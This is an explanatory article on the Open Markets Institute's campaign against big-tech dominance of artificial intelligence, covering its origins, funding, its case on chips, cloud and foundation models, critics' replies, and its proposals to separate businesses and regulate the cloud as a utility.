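# The Open Markets Institute's campaign against monopoly power in artificial intelligence

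## The Open Markets Institute and the terms of its argument

The Open Markets Institute is an antimonopoly research and advocacy group with offices in Washington and Brussels. Its staff write reports, testify before legislatures, file court briefs and press competition authorities to act against large companies in technology, farming and medicine. Since November 2023 they have argued that a few technology companies are using businesses they already own to gain control of artificial intelligence, and that governments should separate those businesses and regulate them. This argument is rooted in an older dispute about the purpose of antitrust law.

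### Origins, money and people

The Open Markets Institute began as a programme of New America, a Washington think tank. It dates its independence to September 2017, after eight years there, and the split was bitter. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the programme published a statement applauding the fine. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports that a couple of days later New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told the programme's head, Barry Lynn, that he had to leave. Google had given New America more than $21 million. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, was also a donor, according to Hackett's *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (2017).

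The two sides have never agreed on the cause. In emails to his superiors, which The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn insisted that pressure from Google had ended the programme. His colleague Sarah Miller told Axios that Slaughter had described to Lynn a message from Schmidt. Slaughter called the idea that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". In her statement for New America (2017), she blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality" and said she had spent two months trying to help him set up independently. Miller's account is second-hand at best, and Slaughter had donors and a reputation to protect. The timing supports Lynn's account but doesn't prove it.

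The institute now refuses corporate sponsorship and is funded by foundations and individual donors, only some of whom it names. The donor list on its website dates from August 2021 and has thirteen entries above $10,000. Four are anonymous, including one of the two donors above $1 million and the only one between $500,000 and $1 million. The other donor above $1 million is the Knight Foundation. The Hewlett, Kauffman and Nathan Cummings foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations are listed at lower amounts. Funders have disclosed some later support. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant of $715,000 ran from October 2024 to September 2026, and the Schöpflin Stiftung's *Open Markets Institute (OMI)* page lists €150,000 a year for transatlantic work. No technology company appears among the named donors, but outsiders cannot check the unnamed ones.

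The institute is small compared with the companies it criticises. ProPublica's page of its tax filings, *Open Markets Institute*, shows 2024 revenue of $2.87 million, all from contributions, and spending of $3.92 million.

Lynn, a former business journalist, is still executive director. His three books on monopoly and supply chains appeared between 2005 and 2020. According to his Open Markets Institute profile, *Our People » Barry Lynn*, the European Commission has "fully" embraced his efforts to update antimonopoly thinking. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, in which the institute's von Thun and Hanley (2024) complained that competition authorities, particularly in Europe, had until recently been reluctant to break companies up.

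Max von Thun, the first of those two authors, directs the European office from Brussels and leads its research and advocacy. He previously advised British parliamentarians on economic policy and advised businesses on competition rules, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Max von Thun* page. The institute has since given the office more staff and an advisory council, whose members include Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist.

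### What the institute means by monopoly

Lynn and his colleagues count overcharging as one of several harms of monopoly, and seldom as the gravest. A company that others cannot do without can also decide who gets to trade, how much a supplier earns or which newspapers find readers. In their view, the people who depend on such a company are less free, whatever it charges them. The Open Markets Institute therefore calls antimonopoly law "fundamentally political in nature" and sees it as a tool for protecting democracy and individual liberty, and for spreading property widely. It places itself in the tradition of Louis Brandeis, the early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice who warned against the "curse of bigness", and people who share this view are often called neo-Brandeisians.

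The Open Markets Institute opposes the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust law should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Consumer Welfare Standard*, a defence of the idea, explains that courts applying it consider how a business practice affects consumers and set aside alleged harm to particular competitors. The legal scholar Kirkwood cites a 1979 Supreme Court opinion that described the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, as a "consumer welfare prescription". In written testimony to the Senate, Lynn said the real break came in the early 1980s, when policymakers chose to focus on efficiency alone. Lynn (2022) later told a House committee that this philosophy had cleared the way for the destruction of America's independent businesses.

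A hypothetical case shows where the two views differ. Suppose one company owns the operating system on most phones, and an independent firm sells an AI assistant to ten million subscribers at $20 a month. The phone company builds an assistant that is about as good, installs it on every phone and charges nothing. The subscribers gradually leave, and the independent firm closes.

Under the consumer welfare standard, a judge would first consider the $200 million a month that those subscribers save and the benefit to people who had no assistant before. The phone company would probably win unless somebody could show that prices will rise later or that quality will suffer. Lynn would object that one company now stands between most phone users and the shops, newspapers and doctors that its assistant picks for them, and that a low price does not solve that problem.

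The gap between the institute's position and the consumer welfare standard is a little narrower than the institute makes it sound. Quality counts under the standard, so a judge could condemn the free assistant if there were proof that it would lead to worse assistants. The two sides disagree about who has to prove what, and about whether power over speech or livelihoods should count when no buyer is worse off. A judge can at least try to measure price and output, but nobody has a good way to say how much private power is too much for a democracy. Some neo-Brandeisians think it is too demanding to ask for such a measure and would rather have plain rules. But the institute doesn't help its case by blaming corporate consolidation, as cause or contributor, for nearly every major ill in American life, because a claim that broad is very hard to test.

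The view has still had powerful supporters. Kirkwood notes that the heads of both federal antitrust agencies rejected the consumer welfare standard during the Biden administration. One of them, Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had earlier worked on Lynn's team. Support is not limited to Democrats. Meador, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, has called the law's preference for open markets a "legal and moral choice", though he would keep the term "consumer welfare" and reinterpret it.

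### The AI supply chain

AI products depend on a chain of other products, which Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide into four layers in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They illustrate the layers with a user asking ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT is an application that draws on a model, at that time GPT-4. The model runs in Microsoft's data centres, which need chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

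Chips are the bottom layer, where Nvidia and TSMC are still the main companies. In 2024 von Thun and Hanley put Nvidia's share of the design and TSMC's share of the manufacture of the most advanced chips at roughly 80 to 95 per cent. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software developers use to adapt its chips to their purposes, which makes it harder for them to switch to another supplier.

Cloud computing comes next. Customers rent computing power and storage from a provider's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers and together held about two-thirds of the market in 2024. All three also design their own chips.

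The third layer is foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and use as the base for many products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers in late 2026. Other businesses can download and adapt a model if its developer has published it. Otherwise they have to send requests through the developer's programming interface, on the developer's terms.

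The top layer, the applications and devices that reach users, is the most crowded, and Narechania and Sitaraman grant that it is booming. But companies from lower layers own many of its best routes to the public. Google has Android, Chrome and its search engine, and Microsoft has Windows and Office. Apple controls the iPhone, and Meta has WhatsApp and Instagram. The newest products in this layer are agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant or comparing insurance plans. Colville (2026), a policy analyst at the institute, describes them in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* as already a mass-market consumer product.

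### Terms from the railways and the telephone

In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute argues that governments should apply to AI what they learned from regulating "railroads, telecommunications, and utilities". Wheeler (2026) also draws on railway history in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warning that a railway-style crash could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals. Most of the vocabulary is easiest to explain with the example of a railway.

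A railway company that runs the only line out of a coal-mining valley is a *gatekeeper*, because mine owners must go through it to reach their customers. If the company also owns some of the mines, that is *vertical integration*, which means that one company owns several layers of a supply chain. If it gives its own coal the first free wagons while rivals' coal waits, that is *self-preferencing*, which means treating its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it.

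A government can respond with a *non-discrimination rule*, a duty to serve all customers on the same fair terms. The railway must carry every mine's coal at the same rate for the same haul. A *behavioural remedy* is an order that sets rules for how a company acts without breaking it up. For example, a court could let the railway keep its mines but require it to hand out wagons in the order customers request them. Someone would have to keep checking that the railway complies.

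*Structural separation* goes further. A rule or order bars a company from owning two given lines of business, so a company that owns both must sell or spin off one. The famous example is AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a settlement with the US government and kept its long-distance business. The local companies then no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's long-distance calls over a competitor's.

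Separation stops a railway from favouring its own coal, but if the railway is the only line out of the valley, it can still overcharge every mine equally. Under *public-utility regulation*, a regulator continuously supervises an essential service and sets terms of access, safety and sometimes price, as American state commissions long did for local telephone calls. The institute therefore asks for both separation and utility regulation for the cloud.

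The European Union has made "gatekeeper" a legal status. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on designated gatekeepers in advance, without proof of abuse in each case. The European Commission can designate a company for any of the *core platform services* listed in the law, which include search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. A designated company may not, for instance, rank its own products above those of other sellers. Ordinary antitrust law requires proof of abuse first, which can take years. Von Thun and Hanley point out that the Google shopping case took the Commission from 2010 to 2017, and the appeals lasted until September 2024.

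### The 2023 report and what followed

The campaign's founding text is the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), subtitled "Confronting the Monopoly Threat". Lynn, von Thun and their colleague Karina Montoya wrote it, and the institute published it with its Center for Journalism and Liberty on 15 November 2023. Its stated aim was to bring together two largely separate debates, one about the promise and dangers of generative AI, which produces text and images, and one about the harms of monopoly power in the digital age. Von Thun had written on the theme three weeks earlier in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023). That article began with Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which in return committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips.

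The institute's report identified a real gap in the discussion of AI's market structure. Narechania and Sitaraman, writing independently a year later, also saw little discussion of the subject despite the interest in regulating AI, and they cited the report as one of the exceptions.

Von Thun and Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the institute, followed with *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* in October 2024. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, supported that work. The institute's page for the report lists its co-publisher as the Mozilla Corporation, whose Firefox browser competes with Google's, Microsoft's and Apple's. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie wrote a shorter brief, *AI and Market Concentration*, and in March 2025 the Open Markets Institute (2025) sent the White House an alternative to its planned AI strategy. In autumn 2026 the institute published two industry reports, *Right of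 Way* (2026) on robotaxis and *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) on AI agents.

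## The claim that a few companies already control AI

The Open Markets Institute wrote in a summary of its 2023 report that a handful of large companies "have already positioned themselves to control the future of artificial intelligence". A year later, von Thun and Hanley granted that these companies "have yet to fully entrench their power". So the institute is describing a head start that may not last.

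The Open Markets Institute argues that a few companies hold the inputs that AI developers need. It says that because these companies also sell AI products, they can hold back rivals who depend on them, and they benefit from doing so. It also argues that they have used investments and partnerships to make the most promising challengers dependent on them, and that the resulting power harms readers, writers, workers and voters as well as customers. The institute warns that governments will be unable to undo this power if they wait.

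### Who holds the inputs

Von Thun and Hanley list five inputs, of which computing power is the most familiar. The second is data, and the large platforms hold data that newcomers cannot copy, such as years of searches and messages. A popular AI product adds to it, because its developer can use customers' conversations to improve the next version, which then attracts more customers. The third is capital. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple together had about $414 billion in cash in 2024. The fourth is a ready audience for anything new, which these companies have through their existing products. The last is expertise, which is scarce. In one survey, 72 per cent of British IT managers reported trouble recruiting for AI work.

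The market shares quoted in this debate are old. Von Thun and Hanley's figures for cloud computing and advanced chips date from 2024 or earlier. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still uses shares from 2023. It puts the three largest cloud providers at 74 per cent of the cloud market and Nvidia at 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The cloud figure is higher than von Thun and Hanley's two-thirds, but the two estimates probably cover different markets, so the difference does not show a trend.

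According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) later reported 2026 plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total as much as $740 billion, which exceeds that forecast. Very few newcomers could spend even a small fraction of that.

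The market for foundation models looks more competitive. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. By its count, two developers offered the best performance available at a given price three years ago, and eight do now, including some specialised newcomers. A model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the leaders.

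Falling prices alone don't show whether a few companies control AI. Von Thun and Hanley argue that rich companies can sell at a loss for years and outlast everybody else. The OECD adds that agents use far more computing per task than chatbots, so a customer's total bill may rise even as the unit price drops. Still, eight developers are at the front and the lead changes every few months, which would be odd if the owners of chips and data centres could decide who builds a good model.

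In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, goes further and finds "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage." He points out that no layer of the supply chain has a sole supplier. Nvidia competes with AMD and with the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent model developers by August 2025, which he takes as a sign that the need for capital does not keep newcomers out.

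His evidence is weaker for chips and cloud than for models. He mostly counts competitors, but a market with five suppliers is still concentrated if one of them makes 90 per cent of the sales. Some of the $98.7 billion also came from the platforms themselves. Barnett accepts that chips and cloud computing are costly to enter and have fewer competitors than the layers above. The OECD takes a position between his and the institute's. It describes a "mixed picture" of contested models and concentrated inputs, and says more analysis is needed to determine whether this concentration harms competition. The institute is therefore right that a few companies control chips and cloud computing, but it overstates their control of models.

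### Whether an owner would hold back a rival

Owning something that a rival needs is not in itself a reason to withhold it. Suppose a cloud company rents computing power to an independent developer and also sells its own model. It earns a margin of *m* on the rival's rent. If it cuts the rival off, it loses *m*, but a share *d* of the rival's customers will switch to its model. Let *n* be the margin it would earn if all of them switched. Cutting the rival off pays when

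*d* × *n* > *m*

Suppose the rent brings in a margin of $40 million a year and the rival's customers would be worth $200 million. The cloud company breaks even if 20 per cent of them switch. If 30 per cent switch, it gains $60 million and loses the $40 million margin, which leaves it $20 million ahead. If only 10 per cent switch, it gains $20 million and ends up $20 million worse off.

Most of the disagreement is about *d*. If a rival can move to another cloud in a few weeks, it will keep its customers and *d* will be close to zero, but moving is often harder than that. Von Thun and Hanley cite market studies by British, French and Dutch regulators, who found that large cloud providers charged "egress fees" to customers who moved their data out and used contracts and technical limits to discourage switching. These barriers raise *d*. However, customers who lose one developer can choose among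 dozens of others, so the cloud company will win only some of them.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A cloud company might accept losses for several years if it fears that a rival will replace it. It could also give the rival slower service or later access to new chips, which would let it keep most of the rent while still winning some customers. But other companies that rent from it would notice, and some would leave.

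Some companies have withheld access to their data or services, or threatened to. Von Thun and Hanley cite a 2023 report that Microsoft had threatened to cut off search engines that license its index of the web if they used it to build AI chat products. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and Salesforce changed its terms so that Glean, an AI search company, could not use data from Salesforce's messaging service Slack. The European Commission has also ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp.

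None of these companies was cutting off a rival's computing power, and von Thun and Hanley say it "remains to be seen" whether that will become common. This may be because a company that cuts off a cloud customer loses the rent that customer pays. A company that gives a rival free access to its messaging service or shop earns almost nothing from the rival directly, so *m* is tiny and excluding the rival is profitable even if few customers switch. The institute's second step is therefore more convincing for data and audiences than for computing, though the institute discusses computing the most.

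Barnett objects to the whole line of reasoning that a company can use power in one market to win another, which lawyers call "monopoly leverage". He notes that economists and American courts have accepted it only in particular circumstances. In other cases they regard combining two products as harmless or useful, because it saves customers trouble or makes the products work better together. This is a fair warning against assuming that every integrated company harms competition, but it does not settle the cases above, in which companies restricted a rival's access to something it wanted to use.

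### Partnerships as a route to control

By 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google together had invested $6 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft reportedly held nearly half of OpenAI's equity and a right to three-quarters of its profits, and OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also hired the chief executive and much of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, and so got most of the company's value without buying it.

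Von Thun and Hanley regard such deals as close to mergers. They argue that a start-up that needs a giant's money and computing power will not compete hard against it, and that the giant will not build a competitor to its own investment. In their view OpenAI had "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft". They cite Microsoft's earlier voice assistant, Cortana, which the company retired after launching Copilot on OpenAI's technology.

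Barnett sees the same deals as a sensible division of labour. Platforms are good at supplying money and data centres, developers at building models, and most developers work with several platforms at once. Partnerships may therefore have helped competitors enter the market who could not otherwise have paid for computing power. He cites a 2025 report that OpenAI, supposedly tied to Microsoft, had agreed to use Google's chips.

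Events have mostly supported Barnett's argument. Colville reports that since mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have all released personal agents for ordinary consumers, so the partners now sell rival products to the same people. Parekh (2026) reports in *'Aftermath' in AI* that Anthropic also raised $119.5 billion from other sources by listing its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary shareholder votes (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*), so neither Amazon nor Google can outvote them.

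The same filing reports $265.6 billion in fixed payments for computing, more than twice what the listing raised. Anthropic clearly still depends on its suppliers, even if none of them controls it. But a supplier with tens of billions of dollars in contracts at stake has a strong reason to keep serving its customer, because *m* is then very large. A small developer with one cloud contract has no such protection. The institute's third step probably describes that developer's position better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, although the institute uses those two as its main examples.

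### Harm beyond the market

Lynn, von Thun and Montoya wanted regulators to address threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions first. *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business* (Price, 2023), a summary for a publishers' trade group, lists the seven harms they named. Monopolists could make reliable information harder to find, and AI could personalise propaganda. Platforms could keep users hooked, watch their employees and charge sellers excessive fees. Reliance on a few companies' infrastructure would make everybody less secure, and inaccurate machine-written content would degrade essential services.

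It is hard to separate harms caused by monopoly from those caused by AI itself. A newspaper loses readers when people get their answers from a chatbot, and it would still lose them if fifty companies sold chatbots. An employer can spy on staff with a start-up's software, and propagandists can use a model they downloaded for free.

Monopoly matters most when people have to bargain. A publisher can refuse to deal with one of fifty chatbot companies, but it can hardly refuse the company whose search engine sends it most of its readers. *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, Radsch and Montoya's report for the institute, examines the market in which AI companies pay for news and creative work. According to the Social Science Research Council's notice, the report warns that this market will fail unless three structural flaws are fixed, and that AI use is causing publishers' traffic and revenue to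 collapse.

Barnett and the institute nearly agree on copyright. He thinks AI developers have infringed it widely and wants courts or legislatures to enforce it firmly, also a demand in the 2023 report. But he blames weak property rights, while the institute blames the size of the companies doing the copying. If he is right, smaller AI companies in a more competitive market would copy just as much.

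The argument about democracy concerns what companies could do. If a few assistants choose the news for most of the population, their owners can influence an election without anyone noticing. Competition would at least give voters alternatives. The worry is serious, even if nobody can measure it well.

### What waiting would cost

When he and his colleagues released their brief on market concentration, von Thun said, "Now is not the time for a 'wait and see' approach." He and Hanley had described an "ever-narrowing window" in which governments could act. They argue that advantages in data, money and customers reinforce one another, while antitrust cases take years. The history of search supports them. In a working paper, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) notes that European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google's conduct in search, "largely without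 success". Wheeler's warning about a crash also supports acting early, since the independent companies could be gone by the time regulators act.

Barnett answers by listing dominant companies that lost their lead. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived in 2007 and Android in 2008, and both soon became insignificant. The example is a good one, but it also helps the institute, because Apple and Google have controlled the phone market ever since, through nearly two decades of complaints and investigations. ICLE, a law and economics centre that defends the consumer welfare standard, sees "no reason to assume" that AI will develop as earlier digital technologies did, though it accepts that scarce inputs and the incumbents' incentives raise genuine concerns.

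The OECD warns that early action may hamper innovation and that late action may come after concentration has set in. Three years after the institute's first warning, the market for models has more serious competitors than it had then, so governments have not yet missed their chance there. Data centres are a harder case because companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to them every year, and a regulator who waits until 2030 will face much larger owners.

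### When the challenger becomes a gatekeeper

The 2023 report was mainly about Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Colville's November 2026 list of "all the major AI players" includes OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. He fears that one or a few companies will come to dominate personal agents. The institute once described OpenAI and Anthropic as captives, but its European office now counts them among the companies that could become dominant.

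The institute had allowed for this. In 2024 von Thun and Hanley considered OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers can find specialised versions of ChatGPT. They thought it might break Apple's and Google's hold on app sales, or give OpenAI the same kind of hold. They also argued that a model developer that sells its own applications would have reason to favour them over those that other companies build on its model. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* takes up that complaint. Its example is software development, where Anthropic sells the coding tool Claude Code and also supplies models to companies that want to compete with it. The article warns that such a supplier can "pull the plug at will".

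The institute's thesis still holds as a general theory of gatekeepers, and covers more companies, but it needs revising as a forecast. In 2023 the institute argued that existing monopolies in cloud computing and platforms would decide who won in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without owning an operating system, a search monopoly or one of the three large clouds, though they needed money and computing power from the companies that do. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) anticipated this outcome, suggesting that agents could unseat today's platform companies but leave "the structure of the platform economy" as it was, with new companies at the top.

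The wider thesis is harder to prove wrong, because the institute could have blamed Microsoft if OpenAI had failed and can call OpenAI a new gatekeeper now that it has succeeded. However, Colville supplies a test by saying that the risks are lower when users can easily change agents. If people switch freely over the next few years and no company keeps its lead, the institute will have been wrong about this market.

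### Personal assistants

In June 2026 the institute published *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* by Sally Hubbard, one of its senior fellows. The report starts from the legal meaning of "agent", a person who acts for someone else and owes that person loyalty. A lawyer, for example, may not secretly take money from the other side. But an AI agent that books a flight might choose the airline that pays the agent's owner a commission, and it may have better information than the airline about how much the traveller is willing to pay.

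Hubbard makes five recommendations. AI agents that do a human agent's work should have the same fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties of loyalty and care. Individuals should get protections against surveillance, modelled on those that corporate customers of AI agents already have. The other three are transparency with audits, competition and interoperability, and a ban on dominant companies using infrastructure or distribution to shut out rivals. The fiduciary duty is the most original, and it would apply to a small company's agent as much as to Google's.

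Colville is concerned with how companies will first win customers for their agents. A useful assistant has to be easy to reach, so a company has an advantage if it owns the phone or browser platform that people already use. The assistant also needs permission to act inside other applications, which the operating system's owner can grant or refuse. Finally, it needs information about its user. A person's email and calendar contain details of their flights, receipts, appointments and friends, and Google's assistant can draw on Gmail from the first day if the user agrees. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that could support their owners' assistants in ways like these. After a year of use, an assistant will have gathered enough information about its user that switching to another feels like starting again.

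Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, distinguish two dangers. The owner of an operating system might shut out other companies' agents, as Google could through Android. A powerful agent might also become a gatekeeper itself and steer customers unfairly, and OpenAI's agent could do this even if the company had no phone of its own.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined the market most closely. Its *AI agents*, which presents the authority's opinion of 17 July 2026, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 per cent. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* describes this as a share of the global market, and reports that the authority built its own agents and asked them 550 shopping questions as part of the inquiry.

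The authority found that newcomers can enter this market more easily than they can grow in it. They can build an agent on another company's model, but reaching users is expensive without a popular product to put it in, and computing costs rise with every task the agent performs. Agents still account for less than 5 per cent of traffic to online shops. The authority thinks that share could reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030, and that shops might then depend on agents as many now depend on search engines. It warned of self-preferencing, bundling and hidden commercial influence on recommendations, much as the institute does.

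Its six recommendations are milder. It asked governments to apply existing law fully and to watch large companies' investments in competing agent developers. It also wanted users to be able to take their data to another agent, and open standards that no dominant company controls. It did not propose breaking up any company, and it said the opinion does not prejudge future enforcement.

The 84 per cent figure supports the institute's claim about concentration but fits less well with its explanation. Two of the three leaders have no operating system, no widely used email service and no phone. Apple has the iPhone, and Colville himself mentions its "long struggle to make Siri workable". Microsoft put Cortana on Windows computers around the world and still had to retire it. Controlling the devices and software through which people reach an assistant evidently does not make up for a poor one. That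 control may matter much more once several assistants are equally good, and the French authority says their underlying models are already becoming more alike.

FitzGerald, who recently worked on AI and competition policy at the institute, is more hopeful in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*. FitzGerald thinks that the open-source agent OpenClaw and its successors could leave users in control, with no single company watching everything they do, and that the market "is yet to settle". But even an agent that belongs to its user has to open the user's email and act inside other companies' applications, and those companies can block it.

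## The proposal to separate cloud, chips and models

In its 2023 report the Open Markets Institute proposed five immediate actions. Governments would ban gatekeeper platforms from discriminating among the people and businesses that rely on their essential services. They would take cloud computing away from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. They would treat the data that platforms collect while providing essential services as public, and control who may use it under a public-interest regime. They would enforce copyright against platforms that misuse the work of authors and publishers. Finally, they would reverse the investments and partnerships through which large companies had gained influence over AI developers, and block similar deals in future.

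The data proposal needs the most work. Years of searches and messages would help a new AI developer, but they also contain people's medical worries and family quarrels, so a regulator could not simply give everyone access to them. According to Price, the institute wanted competition and privacy enforcers to work closely. That would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether competition or privacy takes priority when they conflict.

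### Three lines between businesses

In 2023 the institute called for separating the cloud from the largest platforms. A year later, von Thun and Hanley suggested three separations, each between two layers of the AI supply chain.

The proposal would first separate cloud computing from AI services. A company that owns both can favour its own AI products, for example by giving them new chips before rival products get any.

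Second, they propose separating foundation models from operating systems. A company that owns both can reserve some of a phone's features for its own model, or build that model into the phone's browser and search box. Users then have little reason to try another model.

The third would separate chips from the cloud. A company that designs chips and also rents out computing can make its chips work best with its own cloud and AI products, putting competitors at a disadvantage. Von Thun and Hanley want improvements in chips to benefit the whole industry.

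They also want to ban the separated businesses from merging again, as happened after the breakup of AT&T. In 2005, one of the local telephone companies that AT&T had given up in 1984 bought it.

Von Thun and Hanley offer these separations as examples of what governments could do, and they are more tentative about the second and third. Yet most of the known cases of exclusion involve data and audiences rather than computing power, which strengthens the case for separating models from operating systems. Even that separation would not cover several of these cases, since WhatsApp, Slack and Amazon's shop are not operating systems.

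### The cloud as a utility

In May 2025 von Thun and his colleague Claire Lavin set out the cloud proposal in the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. They proposed that Amazon, Microsoft and Google spin off their cloud businesses as independent companies. A dedicated regulator would then audit and stress-test the clouds, make them work with one another, and ensure that every customer could use them on fair and open terms. Governments would also move some of their own spending to smaller providers and pay for "public compute", computing power for researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly.

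Von Thun and Lavin's second reason for separation is that a company can use its other products to win cloud customers. For instance, the owner of an operating system that most businesses use could make that system cheaper or easier to run on its own cloud.

The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission on a planned EU law, explains what equal terms would mean. Cloud providers would have to publish their prices, show that they are proportionate to costs, and offer them to every customer. They could not give individual customers special discounts or credits. This would hurt some start-ups, which pay for computing partly with free credits from cloud providers. The institute says the dominant providers earn profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, which it regards as proof of weak competition.

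Like the separated railway, an independent cloud company could still overcharge everybody. But price regulation alone gives an integrated company a new reason to mistreat its rivals. The cloud company in the earlier example keeps serving a rival because cutting it off would mean giving up a $40 million margin on the rival's rent to win customers worth $20 million. If a regulator held the rent to cost, that margin would disappear, and cutting the rival off, or just serving it badly, would become profitable. Separation removes this incentive, which is the best argument for combining it with price regulation.

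Neither measure does much about the size of the cloud companies. The institute cites a Google Cloud outage in June 2025 that disrupted Spotify and other services. An independent cloud company just as large could fail the same way, so protection against outages would have to come from the stress tests and customers' ability to switch providers.

The proposal has some academic support. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites von Thun and Lavin's work, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Solutions for lack of competition and security risks in the cloud computing* describes a similar package by Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist there. But the proposal has little recent precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Why the cloud should be a public utility* concedes that nobody has successfully applied public-utility law to a new industry in decades.

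The institute has since allowed for a milder version. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a brief on the European market by Von Thun and Colville, calls for moving towards "full ownership (or functional) separation" of the three clouds. Under functional separation, the parent company keeps the business but must run it at arm's length, usually with separate management and accounts. This would be easier to achieve, but the parent would still profit whenever its cloud harmed a rival.

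### Why the institute opposes government shareholdings

The institute told the EU that treating the cloud as a utility "does not mean public ownership". It also rejects the idea, which became popular in Washington in 2026, that the government should own part of the AI companies. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a one-time 50 per cent tax, which AI companies would pay in stock to a public wealth fund. President Trump, whose administration had already taken stakes in other companies, had shown interest in something similar.

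The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) of 17 November called such stakes "fundamentally unworkable". A year earlier, *The Corner Newsletter* (2025) had said Trump's strategy of taking stakes in companies important to national security was "geared to fail".

The institute's wider theory suggests one strong objection. If a government owns half of a company, ministers have a reason to leave its monopoly alone, because the government also owns half of the monopoly profits. A break-up or price cap that cost the company $10 billion would cost the public fund $5 billion.

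Public stakes would give the public some of the profits sooner than a lawsuit could, which is a good argument for them. The Nation (2026) points out that antitrust cases can take years while markets move in hours and days, and that European governments own all or part of companies such as Renault and Volkswagen. But a public stake would not help a rival developer that needs computing power or access to users.

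### How the rules would apply to four companies

The institute defines its separations by type of business. The applications below to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic, and Nvidia are inferences from those definitions, not plans the institute has published.

Google owns all four of the businesses that the three rules cover: chips, a cloud, foundation models and an operating system. It could comply with all three by splitting into two companies, one with Android and the cloud and the other with the Gemini models and the chip designers. The 2025 proposal is stricter because it makes the cloud fully independent. Google would then have to split into at least three companies, one with the cloud, one with Android and one with Gemini. The chip designers could join either the Android company or the Gemini company.

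The company that kept Gemini could also keep Google's search engine, Gmail and YouTube. It could still put its assistant at the top of search results and let it read users' email from the first day. The three separations would leave much of Google's advantage in personal assistants intact, so the institute would have to rely on its proposed ban on discrimination to limit it.

In October 2026 the Open Markets Institute called for another split within the same corporate group, between the robotaxi company Waymo and Google Maps. It warned that robotaxi monopolies could threaten public transport, local democracy and people's freedom to move. The case resembles that of the railway that owns coal mines. Someone who looks up a route on Google Maps is often about to pay for a journey, and the app could show a Waymo car before a bus or a competitor's taxi. None of the three general separations would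 prevent this, which suggests that the institute will need to propose more separations as AI spreads to more industries.

**Microsoft** would have to separate its cloud, the second largest, from its AI models and from the chips it designs. It could not own both Windows and the models. But Ramzanali (2025) notes that Microsoft also controls Office, Outlook and GitHub, where many people use AI at work, and the rules would let the owner of Microsoft's models keep all three.

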